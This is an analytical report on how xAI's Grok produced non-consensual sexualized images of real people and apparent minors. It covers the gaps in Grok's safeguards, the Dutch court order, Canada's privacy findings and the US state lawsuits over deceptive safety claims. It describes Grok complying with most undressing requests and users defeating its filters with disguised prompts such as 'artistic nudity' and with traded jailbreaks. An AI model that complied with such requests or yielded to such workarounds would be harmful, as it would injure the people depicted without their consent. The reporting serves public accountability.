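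A service that refuses to edit images of anyone who looks under 25 will reject many images of adults, but lowering the cutoff to 18 will let through some images of 16-year-olds.

A photo does not show whether the person in it consented to an edit. The file is identical whether a woman uploaded it herself or a former partner did, so a service has to learn about consent from another source. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, 35 attorneys general asked xAI to let X users control whether Grok may edit their content. That would help people who post their own photos. But Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford noted in an interview with Landers, Cuevas and Craig, published in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that other people can post pictures of someone who has no account.

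A service can avoid all three questions by refusing every request to put a person in an uploaded photo into more revealing clothes. It then only has to recognize that the photo shows a person and that the edit would leave them wearing less. But it also refuses users who have the person's consent, such as a shop that has hired a model.

xAI could have kept its adult mode under this ban. Grok could still have made nude pictures of invented adults from text alone while refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. The ban would have protected the woman in the coat, but xAI would have needed a separate filter for text prompts that name a celebrity.

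### Where Grok's known measures fit

| Stage | Known measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Images from the @Grok account for paying users only | X's announcement |
| Location | Geoblock on pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear | X's announcement |
| Prompt | Filters for requests about minors, strengthened around 4 January, and classifiers on every prompt | Lawyers' letter of March, company statement of November |
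| Model training | No safeguard described, and some staff labeled AI-made nudes | Former employees |
| Finished image | Classifiers on every image | Company statement of November |
| After posting | Removal, suspension and a lawsuit against a user | X's statements, court filing |

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that in January the website did not ask for a user's age and the app accepted whatever age the user gave.

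The table leaves out the 14 January block on the @Grok account because X described it only as "technological measures" and did not say at which stage it worked. The account later refused to produce bikinis but still produced leotards, which would fit a prompt filter that listed only a few garments, or an image classifier trained on too few kinds of clothing.

The lawyers' letter that xAI and X sent on 6 March to Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that was suing them, also describes a broader measure. According to the letter, quoted in Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), "stringent technical safeguards" had restricted pictures of real people in revealing attire worldwide since at least 20 January. The letter lists the @Grok account, the chatbot tab in X and Grok.com as covered, but not the standalone app.

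If these safeguards existed, they worked badly, because later tests by Reuters and The Verge still produced sexualized pictures. The word "restricted" may be literally true, since some requests failed.

xAI's lawyers told the Dutch court that a guarantee of 100% compliance was technically impossible. The company also argued that it should not pay for the actions of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The technical point is correct. If filters as good as OpenAI's had screened the 3 million sexualized images that the CCDH estimated, a miss rate of 4% would have let through about 120,000. But that would have been a reduction of 96%, and the impossibility of perfect filters doesn't explain why about two-thirds of Reuters' requests still worked in late January.

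### What former employees told The Washington Post

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported in early February 2026 that xAI had loosened its controls on sexual material during 2025. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, some anonymously, and obtained documents.

In a waiver from spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who shaped Grok's responses to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Source code from Grok.com also contained instructions for a sexual AI companion called Ani. These documents show that xAI developed sexual content on purpose, which was already clear from its launch of a "spicy" mode that August. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported at the time that the generator lacked many guardrails.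 But the waiver and the companion instructions, as quoted, don't mention photos of real people.

The evidence about real people comes from the interviews. Three people said xAI originally told staff reviewing Grok's output to skip sexual material so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That estimate is one worker's recollection of an unknown selection of requests, but it is close to the 82% Reuters measured in January.

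Two people said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said that X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Siddiqui and colleagues do not quote the warnings, so the claim that management ignored them depends on these sources. In any case, the problem was public by June 2025, when a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views.

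According to two people, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people moderated Grok's images. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behavior, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just before X added the edit button.

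A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, supports the general picture. Kim says he complained about a lack of safety staff and support in December 2024, after xAI released Grok's image model. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) also states that most of the safety team left after xAI fired him in September 2025. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* notes that these are allegations by a man seeking damages. Most of his complaints concerned racial bias and weapons.

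Accounts differ on Musk's role. Kim blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and says that Musk expected proper safety testing. *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba, who led research and safety, left in February 2026. But a former employee told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the same person said there was "zero safety" at xAI, including in the image model. That is not literally true, since Grok did refuse some requests.

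Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed questions, and X did not answer a separate set. Musk has defended the lack of a safety department by saying that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either. After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team. One advertised job included building models to detect forbidden content in areas such as child safety.

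### Why some versions of Grok stayed open

It is well documented that X restricted the public account more effectively than the other versions of Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues add that xAI had promised to extend the geoblock to the Grok app, a point most January reports left out. They found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app afterwards. A block limited to places "where such content is illegal" may well have allowed this.

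None of the documents they describe records how the companies decided what to restrict, so any explanation is an inference.

Part of the answer may be where the engineers put the block. A filter on the @Grok account covers only requests made through that account, while a filter in the image system that all versions of Grok share would have protected the woman in the coat everywhere. According to the Dutch judgment, the "Edit image" button sends users to the Grok app or website, so even a request that starts on X could end up in a product with weaker rules. Poor contact between X's safety staff and xAI would make such gaps more likely, as would a shortage of people to close them.

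The public account was also the most urgent problem for the company, because journalists and regulators could see the account's posts and EU platform law applied to X but not to the website or app. A company under pressure from governments would naturally start with that account.

Many critics suspect a commercial motive. Oregon and Virginia allege that xAI built the spicy mode to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Knobloch's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated* suggests that xAI may have produced the deepfakes intentionally to make X more interesting. Dodds's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* says Musk reportedly told engineers to emphasize sexual features. The Post's own report is more cautious, saying that Musk pressed for more use of Grok and that xAI embraced sexual material as part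 of that effort.

Grok's downloads grew during the scandal, with the daily average 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement had reached a record, according to an article in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). This growth does not show that the company planned the scandal. If the aim had been traffic on X, closing the @Grok account's image tool would have been an odd choice, since that tool was attracting the traffic. A wish to keep the app's paying customers fits the pattern better, though there is no direct evidence for it.

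Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Grok's weak safeguards. Pfefferkorn said that effective safeguards are hard to build and that American law has no exception for researchers who test whether a model will make illegal images. The law is an obstacle to testing for CSAM, but xAI's rivals face it too, and it did not prevent xAI from testing whether Grok would put a consenting adult employee in a bikini. xAI may also have had a partial safeguard already. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) says that the standalone image generator of August 2025 made it somewhat harder to use real photos, unlike the "Edit image" button that X added in December.

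## What courts and regulators concluded about the fix

Courts and regulators can ask a company for evidence that journalists can't get, such as its own account of its safeguards and proof that they work. In the first half of 2026, a court in Amsterdam and Canada's privacy commissioner examined the companies' evidence and found it insufficient, though neither measured how often Grok still undressed people. Three Asian governments that had blocked Grok restored access after receiving assurances. The main British and EU investigations were still undecided late in 2026.

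### Offlimits against xAI and X

Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that Grok stop undressing real people without their consent and stop making CSAM. It received no reply. On 24 February it served summonses on xAI, X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that runs X in Europe. The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, six days before the hearing. They wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok in X, Grok.com or the @Grok account permitted the generation of NCII or CSAM.

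That letter is the closest the companies came to making the claim journalists had attributed to Musk in February. It concerned consent, had no geographical limit and excluded only the standalone app.

At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits told the lawyers that its tests still produced such material. It gave no details, so the lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. After the meeting, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and got a video of him undressing. On 11 March, it sent the companies examples from 9 March and wrote that both free and paid accounts could produce such material.

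A judge at the Amsterdam District Court provisionally found that the video broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether the man consented, or that this involved processing his personal data. The ruling does not identify the man, who may well have agreed to help with the test, but Grok had no way to verify this, as in the Reuters test.

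The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok in X refused them, but the judge still had doubts. Their answer covered only that version of Grok, and the judge had also asked why the January safeguards apparently did not apply to the standalone app. If Offlimits used the app, both sides could have reported their results correctly.

The companies' own arguments also counted against them. They said that Grok could not generate CSAM, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such tests are illegal, so they had no evidence for a categorical claim. Offlimits had submitted pictures of an invented girl whom it described as about 14. One picture was sexualized but not nude. The judge could not establish the girl's age and left open whether the picture was illegal, but took it as another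 reason to doubt the safeguards.

Offlimits also submitted a Guardian article from 16 January, two days after X's announcement. Guardian reporters had turned photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis and posted the result publicly on X with no sign of moderation. This is better evidence about women than most of the January tests, which showed men or did not give the person's sex.

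The ruling came from a *kort geding*, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge decides what seems plausible without a full trial. Offlimits had to raise justified doubt about the safeguards, and the companies then had to show that they worked. One video was enough to raise that doubt, especially against a categorical denial. It would have counted for less if the companies had said only that Grok refuses most such requests. The video shows that some version of Grok would still undress a real man seven weeks after 20 January, the date by which the companies said strict safeguards were in place.

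The companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only a tool they use. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, regardless of who is liable for them.

### Where the Dutch order applies

The order, which the judge issued on 26 March, contains two bans with different limits, so two published descriptions of its reach are not quite right. Reuters' *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026) places the ban "in Netherlands". Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, said in a statement by Offlimits (2026) that "it applies worldwide".

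The order bans xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that partly or wholly undresses residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. The ban applies wherever the user is, so xAI breaks the order if someone in Texas has Grok undress a woman living in Utrecht without her consent. It doesn't cover images of people who live elsewhere, even if the user is in Amsterdam, though those images may break other laws.

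The ban on CSAM applies to acts that take place in the Netherlands. xAI may not make, distribute, offer, display or possess such material there, including pictures of invented children. Rechtbank Amsterdam's (2026) official summary of the Dutch text puts both limits in one sentence, which probably explains some of the confusion. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) also combines them as if they belonged to a single ban.

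Hoving argues that because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives, the only safe way to protect Dutch residents is to stop it from undressing anyone. Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*, presents this as Offlimits' argument and describes the ruling as covering Dutch residents. The argument is convincing about what compliance would take, but xAI would not owe a penalty under the ruling if Grok undressed someone who lives outside the Netherlands, such as a woman in Leeds.

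Offlimits also said that the court had granted all its claims, but the judge granted less than it had asked for. Offlimits had requested a ban on undressing people without consent, "in any event" (at a minimum) for people living in the Netherlands. The judge left out "in any event", which limited the ban to those people, and dismissed the rest.

The court also barred X Corp. from offering Grok on X while xAI is breaking the ban on undressing, and barred XIUC from doing so while xAI is breaking either ban. The order against X Corp. is narrower because the company does not provide X in the Netherlands, and a Dutch court cannot rule on pictures of fictional people distributed abroad. All three companies must also confirm in writing that they have complied and explain how (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

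Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. It is unclear whether the companies appealed, sent the written confirmation or incurred any penalty. WIRED's June review found that Grok.com was still hosting deepfakes of real women, but the women reporters have named were not Dutch residents, so those deepfakes do not show a breach of this order.

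### The Canadian findings

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January and published the findings on 11 June. His office concluded that both companies had broken the country's private-sector privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies said users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The office answered that the companies collect the photos and prompts and run the tool as a business.

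The office accepted that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but, much like the Dutch judge, found that they had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness" of those safeguards. It therefore called the complaint well-founded and not resolved. The office relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and it describes no tests of its own.

X said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it gave no totals, so the office could not tell how many remained. AI Forensics had measured a much larger improvement on the @Grok account by mid-January. X may have used a different period or a narrower definition, but its figure is hard to use as evidence without the totals.

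X also reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada, where about 8.8 million people use the platform daily. The number of removals depends on how many people complained and what X accepted as a violation, so it is a poor measure of how many such images Canadians saw. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a comparable figure for Grok's standalone app and website. If so, even xAI could not have known whether Grok had stopped making non-consensual images there.

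The companies also gave the Canadians a timeline that differs from what they had told the public and the Dutch court.

| Statement | @Grok account | Grok in X | Grok.com | Grok app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's announcement of 14 January | Block on editing, already in place | Geoblock only | Not named | Not named |
| Lawyers' letter to Offlimits, 6 March | Safeguards by 20 January | Safeguards by 20 January | Safeguards by 20 January | Not named |
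| Answers to the Canadian commissioner | Safeguards on 8 January | Safeguards on 14 January | Safeguards on 14 January | Safeguards on 14 January |

The lawyers wrote "as of at least 20 January", which allows for earlier dates. The 8 January date also fits the fall that AI Forensics measured on the account by 13 and 14 January, and makes it more likely that a filter caused much of that fall. The date for the app and website is harder to believe, because Gizmodo and The Verge still got sexualized pictures there afterwards. Either the companies meant only explicit pictures when they told the Canadians about "sexualized deepfakes", or the measures were in place and did not work.

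The companies were slow to act, even by their own dates. They said they began investigating on 28 December, and the first technical block came 11 days later. In the meantime, the @Grok account posted millions of sexualized images. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss", but many other users asked plainly.

The office also examined the companies' privacy risk assessments. In its assessment, xAI had rated the occasional sexualized deepfake a "low" risk. It did not consider the @Grok account separately because, it said, the account only gave users another way to reach the same image tool. But the account also published the resulting images, which caused much of the harm. X did not update its assessment to include the Grok Imagine model until March 2026, and in that update it wrote that the December incident "evidences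 the effectiveness" of its incident response procedure.

Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they declined. The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026) reports that the commissioner has no power to impose fines or compel changes.

The companies disputed the findings but accepted the other recommendations. They promised an annual audit by an independent third party, documents showing that they look for sexualized deepfakes without waiting for an incident, and quarterly reports with statistics. xAI added that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors, and had stopped free users from generating images in the standalone product's Imagine tab. The January restriction to paying users had covered only the @Grok account.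 Even after the Imagine change, free users could still generate a limited number of images in the Chat tab.

If the companies keep these promises, the audits will be far better evidence than any available so far, because an auditor could see refused requests as well as successful ones. Some of the documents were due within six months of the findings, by around 11 December.

BetaKit's report on the findings, *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, quotes the view that such measures "should've been put in place at the outset".

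### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the Philippines followed. All three had restored access by early February, after the companies said they had added safeguards or promised to add them. Indonesia restored access conditionally and kept the option of blocking Grok again.

Lifting a block shows only that a government was satisfied, since it can accept an assurance without testing it. Reuters tested Grok by sending it requests in late January, around the time the blocks were ending, and Grok complied with most of them. But the reporters were in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Grok may have been stricter in Southeast Asia, since X had said it would geoblock some pictures according to local law. The assurances could have been accurate in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur while Grok was still undressing people in pictures elsewhere.

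### Investigations without a decision

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later, after X's announcement, Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept investigating. The investigation concerns XIUC's duties as the operator of a social network. It does not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can examine, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*. A finding against XIUC would therefore have little bearing on pictures that people make in the Grok app and keep to themselves.

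On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes access pornography on X, and XIUC fixed this at once. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. By then Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding against XIUC. It would have to issue one and let the company respond before it could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

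The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions "investigative findings" that Grok still sexualized people when users said those people had not consented. The article attributes these findings to Reuters, not Ofcom, and they match the news agency's test from early in the year. The article also mentions new restrictions on Grok but doesn't describe them.

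The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that point the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. That judgment was about X's efforts. Reuters ran its second batch of tests over the next two days and showed how much the filters still let through.

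The case was still undecided on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed what the outcome would mean. X had published three annual risk reports under the act, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X a "low risk item", much as xAI's privacy assessment had rated sexualized deepfakes. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, it could penalize X for the missing assessment without deciding how well the January filters worked. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* reports that the Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

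Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened investigations of both XIUC and xAI in February, so it can examine the app and website, which Ofcom cannot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises XIUC under the GDPR, began an inquiry the same month.

California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation of non-consensual sexual images. Prosecutors in Paris searched X's offices in February. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Proving this would not show whether the later restrictions worked.

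### What counts as illegal

X's geoblock applied only where the pictures were illegal, and Musk promised only that Grok would refuse illegal requests. Both therefore depend on legal definitions, which vary a great deal. The table compares how four sets of rules would apply to a common request to put a clothed adult into an ordinary bikini without their consent.

| Rules | Conduct they target | Ordinary bikini edit |
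|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing an intimate image, or threatening to | Generally not covered |
| Intimate-image offences in England and Wales | Sharing, creating or requesting one | Arguable |
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam judge applied it | Using a person's photo to make a sexual image that partly undresses them | Probably covered |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Offering AI that undresses people without consent | Not yet tested |

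Under the American act, an intimate image is one that shows uncovered genitals, an uncovered female nipple, sexual acts or sexual fluids on the body, among other things. A bikini normally covers enough to keep a picture outside this definition. An AI-made picture must also look authentic to a reasonable person, so an obvious cartoon does not qualify. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove a qualifying image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. These rules do not forbid Grok from making such a picture of an adult for a user who keeps it private.

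English law covers more, because it treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed if they are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. A "transparent bikini", which many users requested, would therefore qualify. An ordinary bikini is harder to classify, since it covers about as much as underwear but is a different garment. These definitions also affect Ofcom's case, because the duties still at issue concern illegal content. Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

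The Amsterdam judge applied a test closer to what most people mean by non-consensual images. It covers any sexual image in which Grok partly or wholly undressed a real person without their express consent, regardless of which body parts are visible. The Dutch ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, so xAI could still break the order even if X geoblocked every user there.

Minnesota was the first American state to ban AI-made fake nudes, and xAI is challenging the ban as unconstitutional. In September a federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). If xAI wins, its own promise will no longer require Grok to refuse requests for such images in Minnesota.

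The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament had backed it by 569 votes to 45 on the day of the Dutch ruling. The ban targets the tool itself, so regulators would not have to wait for someone to publish an image. Its effect on Grok is uncertain because Grok is a general chatbot that has been used to undress people in images, while the typical nudification app does little else. If the ban covers Grok, a geoblock that applies wherever such images are illegal would have to stop users in all 27 member countries from creating them without the consent of the person shown, including in the app and on the website.

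## Lawsuits that call the safety assurances deceptive

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X Corp. and SpaceXSI, the maker of Grok. The states allege that the companies deceived consumers by presenting X and Grok as safer than they were, a different charge from making or publishing the images. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, though the city of Baltimore had made much the same claim in March. The plaintiffs have not yet proved their claims in court.

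### How a safety claim can break the law

Consumer-protection law covers what a business tells its customers. If a landlord advertises a secure front door knowing the lock is broken, the advertisement is misleading, regardless of who later steals something. Similarly, a user may be to blame for asking Grok to undress a woman, and the company may separately be to blame for telling the public that Grok wouldn't do it.

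The wording differs from state to state. Baltimore's ordinance follows Maryland law, which City of Baltimore quotes at length. The plaintiff has to show that a statement or other message to consumers was false or misleading. A statement qualifies if it has the "capacity, tendency, or effect" of misleading people, even if it is literally true. A business can also break the law by leaving out a material fact, meaning one that matters to a consumer's decision, such as whether to upload a photo or pay for a subscription. The practice is illegal "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled", so Baltimore doesn't have to find a resident who read X's rules and believed them.

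Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for users' posts, is a weaker defense than usual here because these claims concern the companies' own statements. In October 2025, a Richmond judge held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred Virginia's claims that TikTok had misled parents about the app's content, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Virginia brought those claims under the same statute it now uses against Musk's companies. The ruling only allowed the TikTok case to go ahead, and another judge could disagree.

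### Which assurances the suits cite

According to Silverman, Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's ban on exploiting children. It also cites X's 14 January announcement, and points to later tests and investigations as evidence that the measures did not fully solve the problem.

Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make non-consensual images with the standalone app and website. The quotation comes from *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne. Baltimore relies mostly on the published rules of X and xAI, but also accuses the companies of announcing "guardrails" that users could easily get around.

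| Assurance | Cited by | Problem for the companies | Problem for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation | Oregon, Baltimore | X's own chatbot account posted sexualized images of apparent children | A rule does not promise that nobody will break it |
| xAI's ban on sexualizing or exploiting children | Oregon, Baltimore | Grok made such images on request | The policy sets rules for users |
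| Block on the @Grok account, 14 January | Oregon, Virginia | X did not mention that the app and website remained open | X named the account, and no January test clearly shows the block failing there |
| Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people" | Baltimore | The claim is false | The companies probably did not make it |

Baltimore's lawyers argue that the companies "themselves, are violating" the rules through Grok. This is a better argument than saying X enforced its rules poorly, because a platform that bans spam and misses some of it has not lied about its rules. Here, the @Grok account itself posted a sexualized picture of a girl. The companies can reply that the account only did what a user asked, but they had built it to publish the results automatically.

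The announcement of 14 January matters most for the dispute over whether Grok had stopped. Its literal promise covered little beyond the @Grok account, so the states' best argument is that it misled people by omission. During a worldwide scandal, X said that its chatbot's account would no longer undress people but did not mention that the Grok app still would. Many ordinary readers would have concluded that Grok had stopped. In the companies' favor, X did name the tools it was restricting, and journalists wrote the broadest versions of the claim.

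The statement that news outlets attributed to Musk in February would be weak evidence of deception because it is their paraphrase. The lawyers' letter of 6 March, which denied that Grok permitted NCII, would also be weak evidence because it went to a Dutch nonprofit, not to consumers in Oregon or Virginia.

The attorneys general went further in their public comments. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Virginia's Jay Jones as saying that xAI and X had told consumers "time and again" that they were protected, and that this "was false". Oregon's Dan Rayfield spoke of "non-existent safety measures" in a statement that Silverman quotes. That is an exaggeration, since some measures clearly existed by mid-January. Oregon's argument that they did not fully solve the problem is easier to defend.

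Some of Baltimore's evidence is weak. Its lawyers treat the phrase "maximal truth seeking" as an assurance that Grok has safeguards against abuse, but the phrase is about truth, and their footnote cites a Substack newsletter called *Grok Thinks*.

### Who was misled

According to the Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026), the case is about the millions of Virginians with X accounts who received "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe". A clear example would be a woman who kept posting photos of herself because she believed Grok would no longer undress her, even if nobody ever altered her pictures.

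A woman who has never used X may suffer far more than most X users if a former partner uploads her photo to Grok, but the companies' statements did not influence anything she did. A claim that Grok is a defective product, like Ashley St. Clair's, therefore suits her better than a claim of deception.

Baltimore applied the national rate of X use to its population and estimated that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have accounts. The figures in the lawsuit's footnotes give about 173,000, slightly below that range. The city's lawyers add that these residents were "directly exposed" to Grok's images or to the risk of having their own photos altered. The risk of alteration is plausible for anyone who posts photos, but having an account does not mean someone saw the images.

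### The safeguards that were allegedly missing

Oregon says Grok lacked several protections that are standard in the industry, including adequate red-teaming before release (having testers try to make the product misbehave), filters on prompts and finished images, independent third-party evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks people use to get around restrictions.

SpaceXSI says it now checks every prompt and image. Oregon's claim about December could still be right if the company added or improved those checks later. The Reuters comparison with rival chatbots helps the states because the rivals refused.

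Virginia also quotes Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. The prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Those words can describe a 19-year-old, but this is a bad rule for a tool that cannot check anyone's age. The company had published the instructions, which makes it harder to argue that it concealed them, although few consumers would have read them.

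The states' evidence about marketing has a similar weakness. xAI advertised Grok as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and promoted a "spicy" mode. This marketing supports the claim that xAI chose weak limits to attract users, but it also shows that xAI told the public Grok was less restricted than its rivals. Still, a consumer could reasonably have expected Grok to make nude pictures of invented adults and also trusted the rules against sexualizing real people.

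The plaintiffs also make claims that don't depend on the assurances being false. Oregon calls some of the companies' practices "unconscionable", and Baltimore calls them unfair. Under the federal guidance that Baltimore cites, unfairness depends partly on whether a practice injures consumers and violates established public policy.

### The child-exploitation reports

American companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children through its CyberTipline. According to the Oregon complaint, as Silverman describes it, xAI and X Corp. together submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an 88% increase. Oregon cites the increase as evidence that Grok's safeguards were poor.

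That may be right, but the number of reports depends both on how much abuse there is and on how much of it the companies notice and report:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

The companies could have produced this increase by reporting 75% of incidents instead of 40%, even if the number of incidents had stayed the same. A 50% rise in incidents would have had the same effect if the share reported had also grown by about a quarter.

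Abuse and reports of it probably both rose in January. Grok made far more sexualized images around New Year than before, which would mean more abuse. The companies were also strengthening their filters, and a request they catch can lead to a report even if Grok never makes the picture. News coverage probably also prompted more users to complain.

The totals cover all suspected exploitation that the two companies reported, not just Grok's images. Even if the companies had reported each of the roughly 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children in the CCDH's estimate once, all in January, those reports would account for less than a quarter of the 103,000 additional reports. The rest must have come from better detection or other material, such as private Grok images and ordinary uploads to X. A breakdown by tool would show how much of the increase came from Grok.

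xAI alone submitted more than 135,000 reports over a longer period beginning in 2025. Fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Oregon takes the reports as a sign that the companies knew about exploitative material before the scandal.

Even with a rate below 10%, the other reports may describe real crimes, but a report is of little use if it doesn't help investigators find the person responsible. Dupré goes too far in calling more than 90% of xAI's reports "completely useless", since the word "initially" leaves open that investigators could get the missing details later. Still, the figure weakens the company's assurance that it notifies law enforcement. That assurance is literally true, but most people would assume that such a notification contains enough information to act on.

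### Does blaming users answer the charge?

SpaceXSI responded to the suits by blaming people who broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. The company is right that these people bear responsibility and that making sexual images of a child is a serious crime. It has also sued some of them, as in the July suit that Moon reported, and by late November it had brought at least three such lawsuits in federal court.

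This defense could partly answer the claim of deception. People who hear that a product has safeguards don't expect them to stop every determined abuser. If Grok usually refused, and getting around its refusals took real skill, the company's general assurances would have been fair.

Getting past Grok's safeguards often took no skill in January, as the Reuters test showed. Baltimore cites a Guardian report from 14 January that users on forums such as Reddit had got past the new safeguards by asking for "artistic nudity". Virginia alleges that users openly traded such prompts, known as jailbreaks, and that the companies failed to fix the weaknesses promptly. If the companies knew about a jailbreak and didn't fix it, they would share responsibility with the users who tried it.

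Suing users also doesn't change whether the company told everyone else the truth. The suits may even help the states, because to win them the company has to show that Grok made the images.

### What the plaintiffs want

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial. It also wants an order against further violations and the money the companies made by breaking the law. Oregon makes similar demands, according to *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026). Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). Baltimore seeks the maximum penalties, restitution and changes to the platform's design.

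The penalty in Virginia's lawsuit depends mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counts each misleading announcement, the total will be trivial for SpaceX. If it counts each misled account holder, a million of them would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

The word "willful" makes what the companies knew important. On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026). The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which lists Oregon and Virginia among the signatories, says they asked how xAI would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing NCII or CSAM. After that letter, xAI could hardly claim not to know that the states considered the January measures insufficient.

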